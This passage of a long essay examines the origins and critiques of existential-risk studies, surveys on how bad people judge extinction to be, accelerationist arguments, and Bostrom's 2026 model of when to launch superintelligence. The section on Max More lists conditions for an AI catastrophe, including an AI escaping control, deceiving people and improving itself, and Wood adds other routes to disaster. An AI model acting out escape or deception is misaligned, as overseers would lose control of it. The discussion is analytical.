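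A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the essay, replied that most of the lock-ins worth worrying about would destroy more than 90 percent of the future's value, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes anyway. The commenter also pointed out that the essay attacks a more precise rule than the one Bostrom proposed. That is fair, since Bostrom had called maxipok a rule of thumb and conceded that it would be less useful if futures varied smoothly. The world government example is still a good reason to treat maxipok as only a rule of thumb.

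MacAskill and Assadi's argument depends on more of the future transhumanists imagined than Bostrom's earth-only calculation did. They name two main ways a modest change today could last as long as civilisation does. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution forever by copying itself and checking the copies for errors. And once groups have settled different star systems, the distances might make each system so easy to defend that the first division of space becomes permanent. If neither happens, norms and governments will probably keep changing as they always have, and after a million years it may hardly matter which ones we chose, but extinction would still be permanent. So a reader who rejects these technologies has less reason to accept Forethought's criticism and more reason to concentrate on survival.

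### Which of the old hopes remain

Radical enhancement is the easiest transhumanist idea to give up. None of the calculations above assumes that people will live longer, think faster or feel happier than they do now. Enhancement matters mainly for how good each future life could be. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best possible use of resources might be more than a thousand times as good as most likely ones, for example because future beings could have experiences far beyond ours. In their informal polls, people generally refused a gamble with even odds of death or an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, which suggests that most people don't value such bliss as highly as a committed transhumanist might. But we didn't evolve to be happy, so our imagination may be a poor guide to what is possible.

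Digital minds and space settlement account for nearly all of the estimated number of future lives. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* cites Bostrom's estimates from *Superintelligence* of at least 10³⁵ human lives, or 10⁵⁸ if digital people are possible, which is 10²³ times as many. Space settlement also adds time. According to Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, descendants who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times as long as the earth stays habitable. These possibilities dominate the calculation even for someone who gives them only a small chance. Without them, there are still 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ future lives to protect, but other good causes are no longer negligible by comparison.

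The earthbound version also assumes that the risk of extinction can fall to about one in ten million per century and stay there, which is what humanity would need to last a billion years on average. Ord estimates that the risk from natural causes alone is a thousand times higher. People who want humanity to remain on earth, much as it is today, would therefore have to prevent war, engineered plagues and dangerous AI for a billion years, and also become much better at stopping asteroids and supervolcanoes.

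## 2019–2026: does the transhumanist origin compromise the field?

Some critics distrust the whole field of existential-risk studies because of the people who founded it. They argue that the field came out of transhumanism, that its definitions still reflect transhumanist values, and that this discredits its conclusions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the first two could be true without the field's warnings being wrong. People who reject enhancement, digital minds and space settlement can still find good reasons to prevent extinction.

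### Where the field came from

Beard and Torres describe three "waves" of research up to 2020, each with its own definitions, values and methods. Transhumanists led the first. They mostly studied one possible cause of extinction at a time, such as an asteroid or an engineered germ, tracing how it might lead to extinction and looking for a point where people could intervene.

Effective altruists began the second wave after 2009. They had no prior commitment to transhumanism, though most still wanted to create as much value as possible. They prioritized problems that were important, tractable and neglected. Many therefore chose AI safety, even if they didn't consider AI the most likely cause of a catastrophe, because nuclear security and climate change already had far more people and money.

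Researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy then introduced a third approach, studying why societies are fragile as well as what might hit them. Three scholars of disaster law in Copenhagen, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, distinguish hazards from vulnerabilities and exposures. If a supervolcano erupts, the eruption is the hazard, failing harvests are the vulnerability, and dimmer sunlight around the world is the exposure that connects them. A list of deadly causes would leave out the quite small shocks that could make a fragile enough civilisation collapse.

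Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who also works in philosophy and public policy, complains that the field prefers "sexy" risks to "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and overfishing. She describes sexy risks as sudden, technological and flattering to human ingenuity. She thinks extinction would be bad because of what it would do to living people, so in her view a catastrophe that kills most of humanity is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone.

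The waves overlap, and many researchers have moved between them. Beard and Torres thought in 2020 that a large portion of the field, maybe a significant majority, were longtermist effective altruists. Transhumanists started the field, but many of its members had not come to it through transhumanism.

Beard has also co-written a history with Bronson that instead places the "true foundation" of the subject with scientists and philosophers who worked during and shortly after the Second World War. In June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago helped produce the Franck report, which foresaw a nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise attack on Japan. Members of the same group started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later that year, and in 1947 it put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. The *Bulletin* moved the clock to two minutes in 1953, after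 the first hydrogen bombs, and back to 17 minutes in 1991, after the Cold War. In early 2023 it stood at 90 seconds.

Since 2007 the *Bulletin* has formally counted climate change when it sets the clock. Research on man-made warming goes back even further, to 1896, when the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius worked out its basic principles. None of these people's work depended on hope for a posthuman future, and some of them had political influence. Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Carl Sagan had been a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation. But Beard and Bronson acknowledge that many of the newer research centres grew out of the view that humanity needs transformative technologies to reach a safer and better future, and must therefore learn to develop them safely.

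The historian Thomas Moynihan traces the idea of human extinction further back, largely to the Enlightenment. It "did not, and could not, exist until a few centuries ago", he writes in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*. Medieval scholars did not see fossils as evidence of lost species, he told Hear This Idea, because they explained them as "jokes of nature", stones that happened to imitate animals. People could also give probabilities only to events that repeat, such as rolls of a die, until Thomas Bayes showed how to reason numerically about events without a track record. Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk depends on such reasoning. Moynihan also describes the Russian cosmists, whose hopes around 1900 were much like those the Extropians held decades later. The cosmists wanted to resurrect their ancestors, become immortal and settle space.

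Transhumanists contributed the category that groups extinction with every other permanent loss of humanity's future, and the Oxford institute that made the category respectable. Other people had already thought about human extinction and tried to prevent it, and a similar field might have formed without transhumanists. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*, which surveyed many of the same dangers and gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. He later helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. A field that had started with Rees would probably have focused more on extinction and collapse, and less on the danger that humans never become posthuman.

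### Whose idea of a good future?

*Democratising Risk*, which Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp first circulated in 2021, examines whether transhumanist values remain in the field's definitions. Cremer had been a research scholar at Bostrom's institute. The paper calls the field's original approach "techno-utopian" and argues that it rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Few researchers accept every part of this approach, and Cremer and Kemp present it as an ideal type, much as we call very different countries capitalist.

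Their evidence is strongest for Bostrom. His papers of 2002 and 2013, which other authors had cited a total of 1,046 times, still supply the most popular definitions of existential risk. In 2013 he had already replaced "posthumanity" with "technological maturity", but he also wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". The transhumanist hope remained despite the new wording, although "may" makes his claim tentative.

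The argument applies less strongly to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 definition, which leaves open what is valuable. But anyone who uses it still has to decide which futures are good, and the people who use it most tend to have similar ideas about that, so their results may not be neutral even if the definition is.

Cremer and Kemp argue that these ideas are far from what most people believe. They doubt that many people would agree with Bostrom that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress belongs in the same class as a nuclear war that kills everyone. They also cite a survey in which only 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Of the 760 respondents to a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

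These figures are limited evidence that the field is unrepresentative. No moral theory had a majority in the survey of philosophers, and deontology, which judges acts by duties and rights, had only about 26 percent, so any field that relied on a single theory would be unrepresentative by this standard. The membership survey describes people who join a transhumanist association. It doesn't measure how many outsiders agree with them, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows.

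Cremer and Kemp also concede that being unrepresentative doesn't make a view wrong. Their main concern is the power of existential risk researchers, who work mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and get much of their funding from very rich donors. These researchers also have influence. A report by the UN Secretary-General discussed existential risks, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord. Cremer and Kemp fear "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will do more harm than good. Bostrom's 2002 argument for attacking countries that refuse to regulate nanotechnology shows why someone might worry about this.

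As a remedy, they want to separate the study of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction and from questions about which society is best. This would work well for much of the field. A volcanologist can estimate the chance that an eruption kills everyone without having any opinion about posthumans. But somebody still has to choose which outcomes deserve study. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might kill nobody, so researchers who counted only deaths would ignore it. They could include it on the grounds that almost everyone would hate to live under it. That is also a value judgement, but far more people share it than believe that staying human would be a disaster.

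### Asking the public

Psychologists have tested some of these intuitions, including Parfit's guess that most people would find the step from peace to near-extinction worse than the step from near-extinction to extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave 1,251 British adults a version of his comparison in which the catastrophe kills 80 percent of humanity. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, the 80 percent catastrophe and extinction from best to worst. Those who ranked them in that order then judged whether the gap between the first two outcomes or the gap between the last two was greater. Anyone who chose the second gap was counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

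The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups. One group answered the plain question, and another answered a version in which the victims were zebras. A third group read about a catastrophe that left people unable to have children but killed nobody. The fourth read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived. The last read that survivors would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The team then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students.

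| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| No more children | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking*

Parfit had guessed right about most people's first reaction. Among the British participants, a reminder of the future roughly doubled the share who agreed with him, and describing a wonderful future more than tripled it. Among the Americans, the result for the version without children did not differ significantly from the result for the plain version. People seem to focus on the victims unless something draws their attention to what would come later.

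This supports the argument from future generations, but it is little evidence about transhumanism. The description of a very good future had no posthumans, uploads or galaxies in it, only people who were much happier and lived in peace. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, which may account for part of the effect. The answers also don't show that people expect such a future. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, participants thought on average that the future would be about as good as the present. When asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, as total utilitarians believe, they gave an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint.

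Schubert and colleagues also found that people who work to reduce existential risk consistently judge extinction to be uniquely bad, even without the prompt. Cremer and Kemp are therefore right that the field's members start from an unusual position, but this doesn't show that other people would reject that position after thinking about it. In both public samples, participants who did better on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The test measures skill at resisting obvious but wrong answers to puzzles, which is not the same as moral insight, so this result supports the field only weakly.

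*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) later surveyed people in the United States and China on how much priority they would give to preventing extinction, but did not repeat the test with a very good future. Between 66 and 70 percent of each sample thought extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the rest considered it neither good nor bad. The median American put the probability of extinction this century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 percent. American participants said the probability would have to be about 30 percent for preventing extinction to be society's top priority, and Chinese participants said about 40 percent.

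When 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another sample, 63 percent had agreed that it should be the "very highest priority" when the question mentioned no other issue. The ranking is the better guide to people's priorities, because it forces them to choose. A 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value did not change those priorities.

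These priorities are hard to reconcile with the probabilities. A 5 percent chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, not counting future people. Perhaps people don't fully believe their own estimates, which can depend heavily on how a researcher words the question. If they do, they have a strong reason to rank the problem higher, whether or not they accept transhumanism or total utilitarianism.

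### The eugenics argument

The most hostile account of the field's origins comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a former longtermist who co-wrote the history of the three waves. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians look forward to the Singularity, and the rationalists here are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Their paper on TESCREAL appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

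Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity's inherited traits, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Gebru and Torres regard transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics that uses technology instead of controlling who has children. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices persisted along with their goal, and that AI companies now build systems that harm marginalised people while talking about safety and the benefit of humanity. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, adds that the people who want to speed up AI and the people who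 fear it share origins in this bundle of ideas.

Transhumanism is historically linked to eugenics through Julian Huxley, who became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959, two years after he wrote about transhumanism. But the comparison depends on what "eugenics" means. Transhumanists oppose letting governments decide who may have children, and *The Transhumanist FAQ* explicitly condemns the old movement's coercion. They do support eugenics if the word covers any use of technology to have healthier or more capable children, but so do couples who screen their embryos for a fatal disease. The argument applies to transhumanists only in this broad sense, yet it relies on the coercive sense for its moral force.

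Some objections to enhancement apply even when people choose it freely. Parents who select embryos for intelligence are still ranking human traits, and if enough of them do it, others may feel they have to. Critics who care about disability have good reason to raise these concerns. But these are objections to one transhumanist goal, not to efforts to prevent pandemics or nuclear war.

Bostrom's 2002 paper is better evidence for Gebru and Torres than Huxley's biography is. Among the crunches, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that humanity slowly becomes less intelligent because its most gifted members have fewer children. This had been a standard fear of eugenicists. He didn't take it very seriously, because IQ scores had been rising for decades and evolution is so slow that other developments would overtake it. He proposed nothing to counter it, and deleting the entry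 would not change any of the paper's recommendations. Still, a researcher from a different background would probably not have listed it.

The email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in 1996, when he was 23, is harder to dismiss. The list's members were discussing offensive ways of communicating. According to Ough, Bostrom gave the example of a crude statement that black people are less intelligent than white people, and wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that he did not dislike black people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear what he had said. Bostrom has said that he apologised within 24 hours.

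Torres found the email about 26 years later. Bostrom learned that it was likely to become public and released it himself on 9 January 2023 with a new apology, in which he wrote, "I completely repudiate this disgusting email." He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability. He did not say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, writing only that this was not his area of expertise. His reticence angered many readers, and a former member of his institute called the apology "insensitive". That August, Oxford cleared him of racism and accepted the apology as sincere.

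Torres and other critics took both documents as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics lay behind longtermism. The email is evidence about what Bostrom believed at 23 and what he thought he could write to the Extropians. It has no bearing on the probability of an engineered pandemic. It matters more to the question of what sort of "desirable" development humanity should protect, because the field has asked people to rely on its members' judgement on that question, and Bostrom wrote about improving human intelligence for much of his career.

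### Is the talk of safety a disguise?

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, offered a more political explanation in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper of April 2023. She argues that effective altruism is a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, transhumanists first tried to promote their technologies as ways to save lives, then found that warning about the dangers worked better. She calls this "inoculation", which means admitting a project's faults in advance so that later criticism does less damage. In her view, people who warn that AI might kill everyone also make advanced AI seem inevitable and present themselves as the right people to develop it.

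Her best historical evidence is a 2002 strategy document by James Hughes, a leading figure in the World Transhumanist Association. Hughes advised transhumanists that they would win more support if they focused on making the technologies safe and fairly distributed. She also cites Open Philanthropy's grants. The foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 in the name of safety, and OpenAI's ChatGPT then set off a race to build larger models. It also gave more than $8 million to research on ageing, a traditional transhumanist cause.

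Gleiberman is right that the founders did not want to give up the technologies. Bostrom said in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence. But he had never hidden this view, and it doesn't make his fears insincere, because a person can want a technology and still fear the dangers of developing it.

The timing also counts against Gleiberman's account. Inoculation is meant for outsiders, but Bostrom first presented his list of existential risks to Foresight and the Extropians, who already wanted the technologies and needed no reassurance. Yudkowsky gave up a plan he had worked on for years because he concluded it would kill everyone. In March 2023, a month before Gleiberman's paper appeared, he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the largest AI systems, which is difficult to reconcile with promoting them. If Gleiberman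 would count both warnings and enthusiasm as advocacy for AI, it is hard to see what evidence could prove her wrong.

Her argument about consequences survives these objections. Money for safety may have sped up a dangerous race, whatever the donors intended. Gleiberman shares many of the field's worries about AI and biotechnology, so she has her own reasons to care whether safety research makes these technologies safer. Her complaint that the field distracts governments with speculative scenarios has weakened as AI has advanced.

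### When an idea's origin matters

The usual reply to these critics is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which medical researchers still use. Even Beard and Torres wrote that the first wave's unpopular values do not necessarily undermine the truth of its claims.

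Rejecting research on existential risk because of its origins would also mean rejecting the field's rivals, the movements against nuclear weapons and pollution. Hermann Muller, whose work on radiation and mutation did much to alarm people about nuclear weapons, signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, but he also campaigned for sperm banks stocked by outstanding men. Beard and Torres describe two of the earliest books on environmental collapse as "dripping with racial prejudice".

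Moynihan objects more generally to histories whose purpose is to delegitimise the values people hold now, and wrote his own partly to show that ideas can make real progress. A hostile essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, *Elites Against Extinction*, pointed out that the word "eugenics" does not appear in the 424 pages of his book *X-Risk*. Whatever the reason for the omission, defenders of existential-risk studies can't consistently dismiss a shameful ancestor such as Huxley as irrelevant to the field's merits while citing its Enlightenment origins in its favour.

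The reply about origins works best for claims that anyone can check. Statisticians can test Galton's methods without trusting Galton, and physicists can recalculate the chance of an asteroid impact. Much of the field's advice depends instead on its members' judgement, so it matters how they became members. Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument for putting the prevention of extinction above everything else, and 20 find it convincing. If those 20 build the field, its researchers will all agree with the argument when surveyed, although 98 percent of the people who heard it were not convinced.

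This kind of selection seems to have affected the field's values more than its estimates of danger. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk whose median estimate for this century was 6 percent, close to the American public's 5 percent. Both groups may have reached their numbers for bad reasons, but there is no sign here that transhumanist enthusiasm has inflated the experts' estimate. The field and the public differ much more over how much priority to give the danger.

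Origins also affect which questions people ask. Even if all of Bostrom's warnings about nanotechnology are correct, the field might have neglected soil erosion because its founders found machines more interesting. Cremer told Ough that researchers should study the institutions and incentives that produce all existential risks, rather than sort the risks into categories such as AI, germs and climate. Factory farming, for example, makes new diseases more likely, but people who worry about pandemics put much of their effort into better protective equipment. Members of Bostrom's institute usually answered that looking for such deeper causes was worthwhile but unlikely to bring a small group quick results. That answer is reasonable for one institute but less so for a whole field.

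Finally, even if Bostrom is right that a permanently human world would be a terrible waste, people who want such a world are entitled to a say before governments take risks to avoid it. Cremer and Kemp therefore want ordinary citizens to deliberate about which dangers to accept. Their proposal leaves out everyone who has not been born. That is a minor flaw on a person-affecting view, but a total utilitarian would object that it excludes nearly everyone whose interests are at stake.

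## 2004–2026: similar hopes, used to argue for speed

Wanting a posthuman future doesn't by itself make anyone cautious. Bostrom reached his cautious conclusion in 2003 by adding other premises, and many people who share his hopes reject at least one of them. He assumed that future people count as much as present ones, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of what is at stake, and that precautions could noticeably lower the chance of an irreversible disaster. He also assumed that a future is valuable only if the beings in it have lives worth living, which might not be true of a galaxy full of busy machines.

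Over the next two decades, several writers dropped one of these premises and concluded that humanity should hurry. In 2026 Bostrom dropped one himself to see what would follow.

### The proactionary principle

In early 2004 Max More's Extropy Institute held an online meeting to answer President George W. Bush's bioethics council, which had criticised the use of medicine to enhance healthy people. More's "proactionary principle" came out of that meeting, and he revised it in 2005. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle. In a mild version of that principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Stronger versions ban a new technology until its makers have shown that it is safe.

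More objected that people who apply such rules count the harm a technology might do but overlook the harm of going without it. Suppose a new medicine would save 10,000 people a year, but there is a 5 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw that would kill 50,000 before doctors noticed. Two more years of tests would show whether it has the flaw. Releasing the medicine now means 2,500 expected deaths from the flaw. A regulator who considers only those deaths would wait for the tests, but waiting means about 19,000 expected deaths among people the medicine would have saved.

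More wanted anyone proposing a restriction to bear the burden of proof and to count the benefits the restriction would prevent. Both demands are compatible with Bostrom's argument. If the flaw in the medicine could kill everybody, the expected deaths from releasing it would rise to 400 million, and by the same arithmetic it would be better to wait.

Bostrom and More disagreed about which dangers should come first. More ranked immediate threats above distant ones and well-established threats above speculative ones. He also ranked irreversible harms above temporary ones, which leaves some room for existential risk. But Bostrom's 2003 argument depends on giving full weight to people in the distant future and taking seriously dangers that nobody has yet observed. More also trusted people to learn from their mistakes, but Bostrom had already pointed out that they can't learn from one that causes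 their extinction.

### "Un-transhumanist in spirit"

In 2015 the sociologist Steve Fuller, who had co-written a book defending the proactionary principle, called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". He was writing on the website of the IEET, a think tank that Bostrom had helped to found. Fuller thought Bostrom had abandoned the movement's outlook because he saw a great upheaval only as a threat, when a transhumanist should see it as an opportunity.

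Fuller's model was Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who planned for life after a nuclear war. Fuller thought a catastrophe was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it, so he wanted people to imagine that the disaster had already happened and redesign the world so that they could carry on. He believed such planning is useful even if the disaster never comes. He gave the internet as an example, though some of the people who built its forerunner have denied that they were preparing for an attack.

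This is sensible advice for disasters people can recover from, but it doesn't help with existential ones. Fuller also took comfort in the worst Cold War scenarios never happening. That is weak evidence, because if the very worst had happened, he would not have been there to write about it.

Fuller also observed that people tend to grow fond of whatever world their technology creates, so he thought success would largely depend on whether a later generation came to see the changes as good. He admitted that those who didn't survive the transition might disagree. Bostrom wasn't especially attached to *Homo sapiens* either, since he wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life". But he thought a civilisation could be satisfied with itself and still have lost most of what was worth having. Fuller's optimism requires giving up any standard that is independent of the civilisation's own judgement.

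### Max More on AI risk

In 2023, when many people were calling for a pause in AI development, More returned to the subject with an essay called "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". One of the best replies came from another transhumanist, David Wood, who runs the discussion group London Futurists. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) agreed with More about the "existential opportunity" but disagreed about the danger.

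More borrowed a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe from the writer Rohit Krishnan. The AI would have to be really intelligent, act as an agent, be able to affect the world, escape control, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. More thought all eight had to hold, so he multiplied their probabilities and got a very small number.

The answer depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to the conditions. If each of the eight has a 50 percent chance, the product is about 0.4 percent, but if each has a 90 percent chance, it is about 43 percent. The conditions also aren't independent, because a very intelligent agent that can improve itself is more likely to escape control. Some aren't necessary, since several AIs could cause a catastrophe together, and an AI that nobody can stop doesn't need to deceive anyone.

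Wood objected that More had described a single route to disaster when there are many. People might misconfigure or hack an AI, or it might meet conditions its designers never expected or interact badly with other AIs. Each extra route raises the total risk. With five independent routes at 5 percent each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 23 percent.

They also disagreed about regulation. More wrote that under precautionary rules, innovations are "guilty until proven innocent", and that forbidding trial and error prevents people from learning. Wood accepted this argument for mistakes that cause local harm, but wanted a different approach where a mistake could ruin the whole world. He compared the situation to travellers who see a beautiful valley beyond a dangerous river. They can look for a good place to build a bridge instead of turning back or jumping in.

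More's low estimate of the risk isn't enough to defeat Bostrom's 2003 argument. Suppose the risk is only one in 256 and a precaution would halve it. If the future could last a billion years, a total utilitarian should accept a delay of about two million years to take it. To justify speed, More also has to give less weight to the distant future, as he did in the proactionary principle.

### Effective accelerationism

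Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began online in 2022, and its name is a play on effective altruism. Its founders wrote under pseudonyms. The best known, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whose computer company is called Extropic.

In "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" (2022), Jezos and a co-author, "bayeslord", wrote that they wanted to follow the "will of the universe". They were referring to a theory that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy. Life is one such form, and they thought markets and intelligent machines continue the same process. They therefore wanted civilisation to grow, spread and use ever more energy. They said they had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and contrasted themselves with transhumanists on this point.

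This has a lot in common with the apparent case for hurrying in "Astronomical Waste", but Bostrom valued energy for the lives worth living that it could support. By that measure, a universe of busy but unconscious minds would be a disaster. The founders measured growth and energy use, which would make such a universe hard to distinguish from a success.

Even if their physics correctly describes what tends to happen, it gives no reason to want it. Viruses also spread by capturing energy. If the process can't be stopped, it doesn't need a movement, and if it can, its supporters have to explain why we shouldn't stop it. The founders' better argument was that strict control of AI would leave it in the hands of a few governments and companies. Bostrom's proposal for a "singleton" raises the same worry.

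Other accelerationists based their case on the interests of people alive now. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the ideas that had turned people against technology. He wrote that people would die if AI were slowed, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He did not estimate how much risk would be worth taking to save those lives.

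### Surgery instead of roulette

In "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), Bostrom considered whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence, and thought it crucial to give such a machine human-friendly motivations. He returned to the question of speed in early 2026 in "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", a working paper labelled version 1.0.

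The paper takes a person-affecting stance, counting only the interests of people who already exist. It sets aside what Bostrom calls the impersonal perspective, which includes all the generations that might follow. He still cites his 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", for the result that very long delays can be worthwhile from the impersonal perspective. When he posted the new paper on LessWrong, he explained that he had meant to analyse both perspectives but had run out of room, and that the other half "might never get done". The 2026 paper therefore develops the person-affecting argument in "Astronomical Waste" without retracting the total utilitarian one.

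Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this fits better than the common comparison to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for no good reason. Without the operation, the patient's chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, or it might bring many more years in better health. Some 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

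The comparison helps correct the idea that not building superintelligence is safe for the people involved. But it is misleading in another way, because when a patient dies in surgery, their family usually survives, and so does the rest of the world.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, people can expect to live about 40 more years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. This is the average (1 ÷ 0.0007) if their yearly risk of death stayed at about 0.07 percent, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. A launch therefore raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

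The result depends almost entirely on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 people already expect, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. Bostrom considers 1,400 conservative because it leaves out mind uploading and any reduction in accidents. The model shows only the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, and Bostrom told a reader that it would be highly misleading to say it shows a 97 percent risk to be acceptable.

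### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that this research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying at the old rate until the launch.

If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, a year's research lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But in his model, 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have benefited from an immediate launch, a loss of 2 points. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so the best wait is only eight months.

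Rearranging his solution shows that people should launch once the risk has dropped to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the speed at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the answer is 18.6 percent. A higher starting risk means a longer wait to reach that level, but the level stays the same. If research halves the risk every year, people should hold out for 3.4 percent. If it removes only a hundredth each year, they should launch at 69 percent, because waiting gains them so little.

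One simplification makes the model's recommended wait too short. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives people 40 more years on average but has too many of them die early, when most people actually die old. The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. With that rate, the formula gives a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The 97 percent figure isn't affected, because it depends only on the averages.

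Bostrom then considers the case where people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 1.8 times as much as 40, and the break-even risk for an immediate launch falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72 percent.

Extra years may also have diminishing returns. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this reluctance with a curve from health economics. Applied directly to years of life, the curve makes a life 35 times as long worth about 14 times as much, which would lower the original 97 percent to 93.

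The table shows how long it is best to wait if research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
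| Diminishing returns | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These changes are modest but become large when research is slow. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by only a hundredth each year, people who don't discount should launch at once, while people who discount at 3 percent should wait 29 years.

The answer would also change if doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, because fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom imagines a 90 percent drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years, and calculates that waiting 50 years would then do less harm than waiting ten does today. Some LessWrong readers thought he should have given more space in the paper to such research and to cryonics. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but noted that longevity research had been slow and that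 hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research will probably advance fastest just after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, good progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that.

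If he is right, a year's delay is most valuable just after the system exists and before anyone deploys it widely. His motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then pause for a few months or years while they make it safe. In one of his examples, AGI would normally arrive in five years, but the best plan is to speed up and launch after 1.3 years.

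He adds that nobody should fix the length of the pause in advance. In another version of the model, developers repeatedly test a system without knowing how dangerous it is. The tests are crude, so a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe still passes four times out of five. Even so, developers do better if they launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures.

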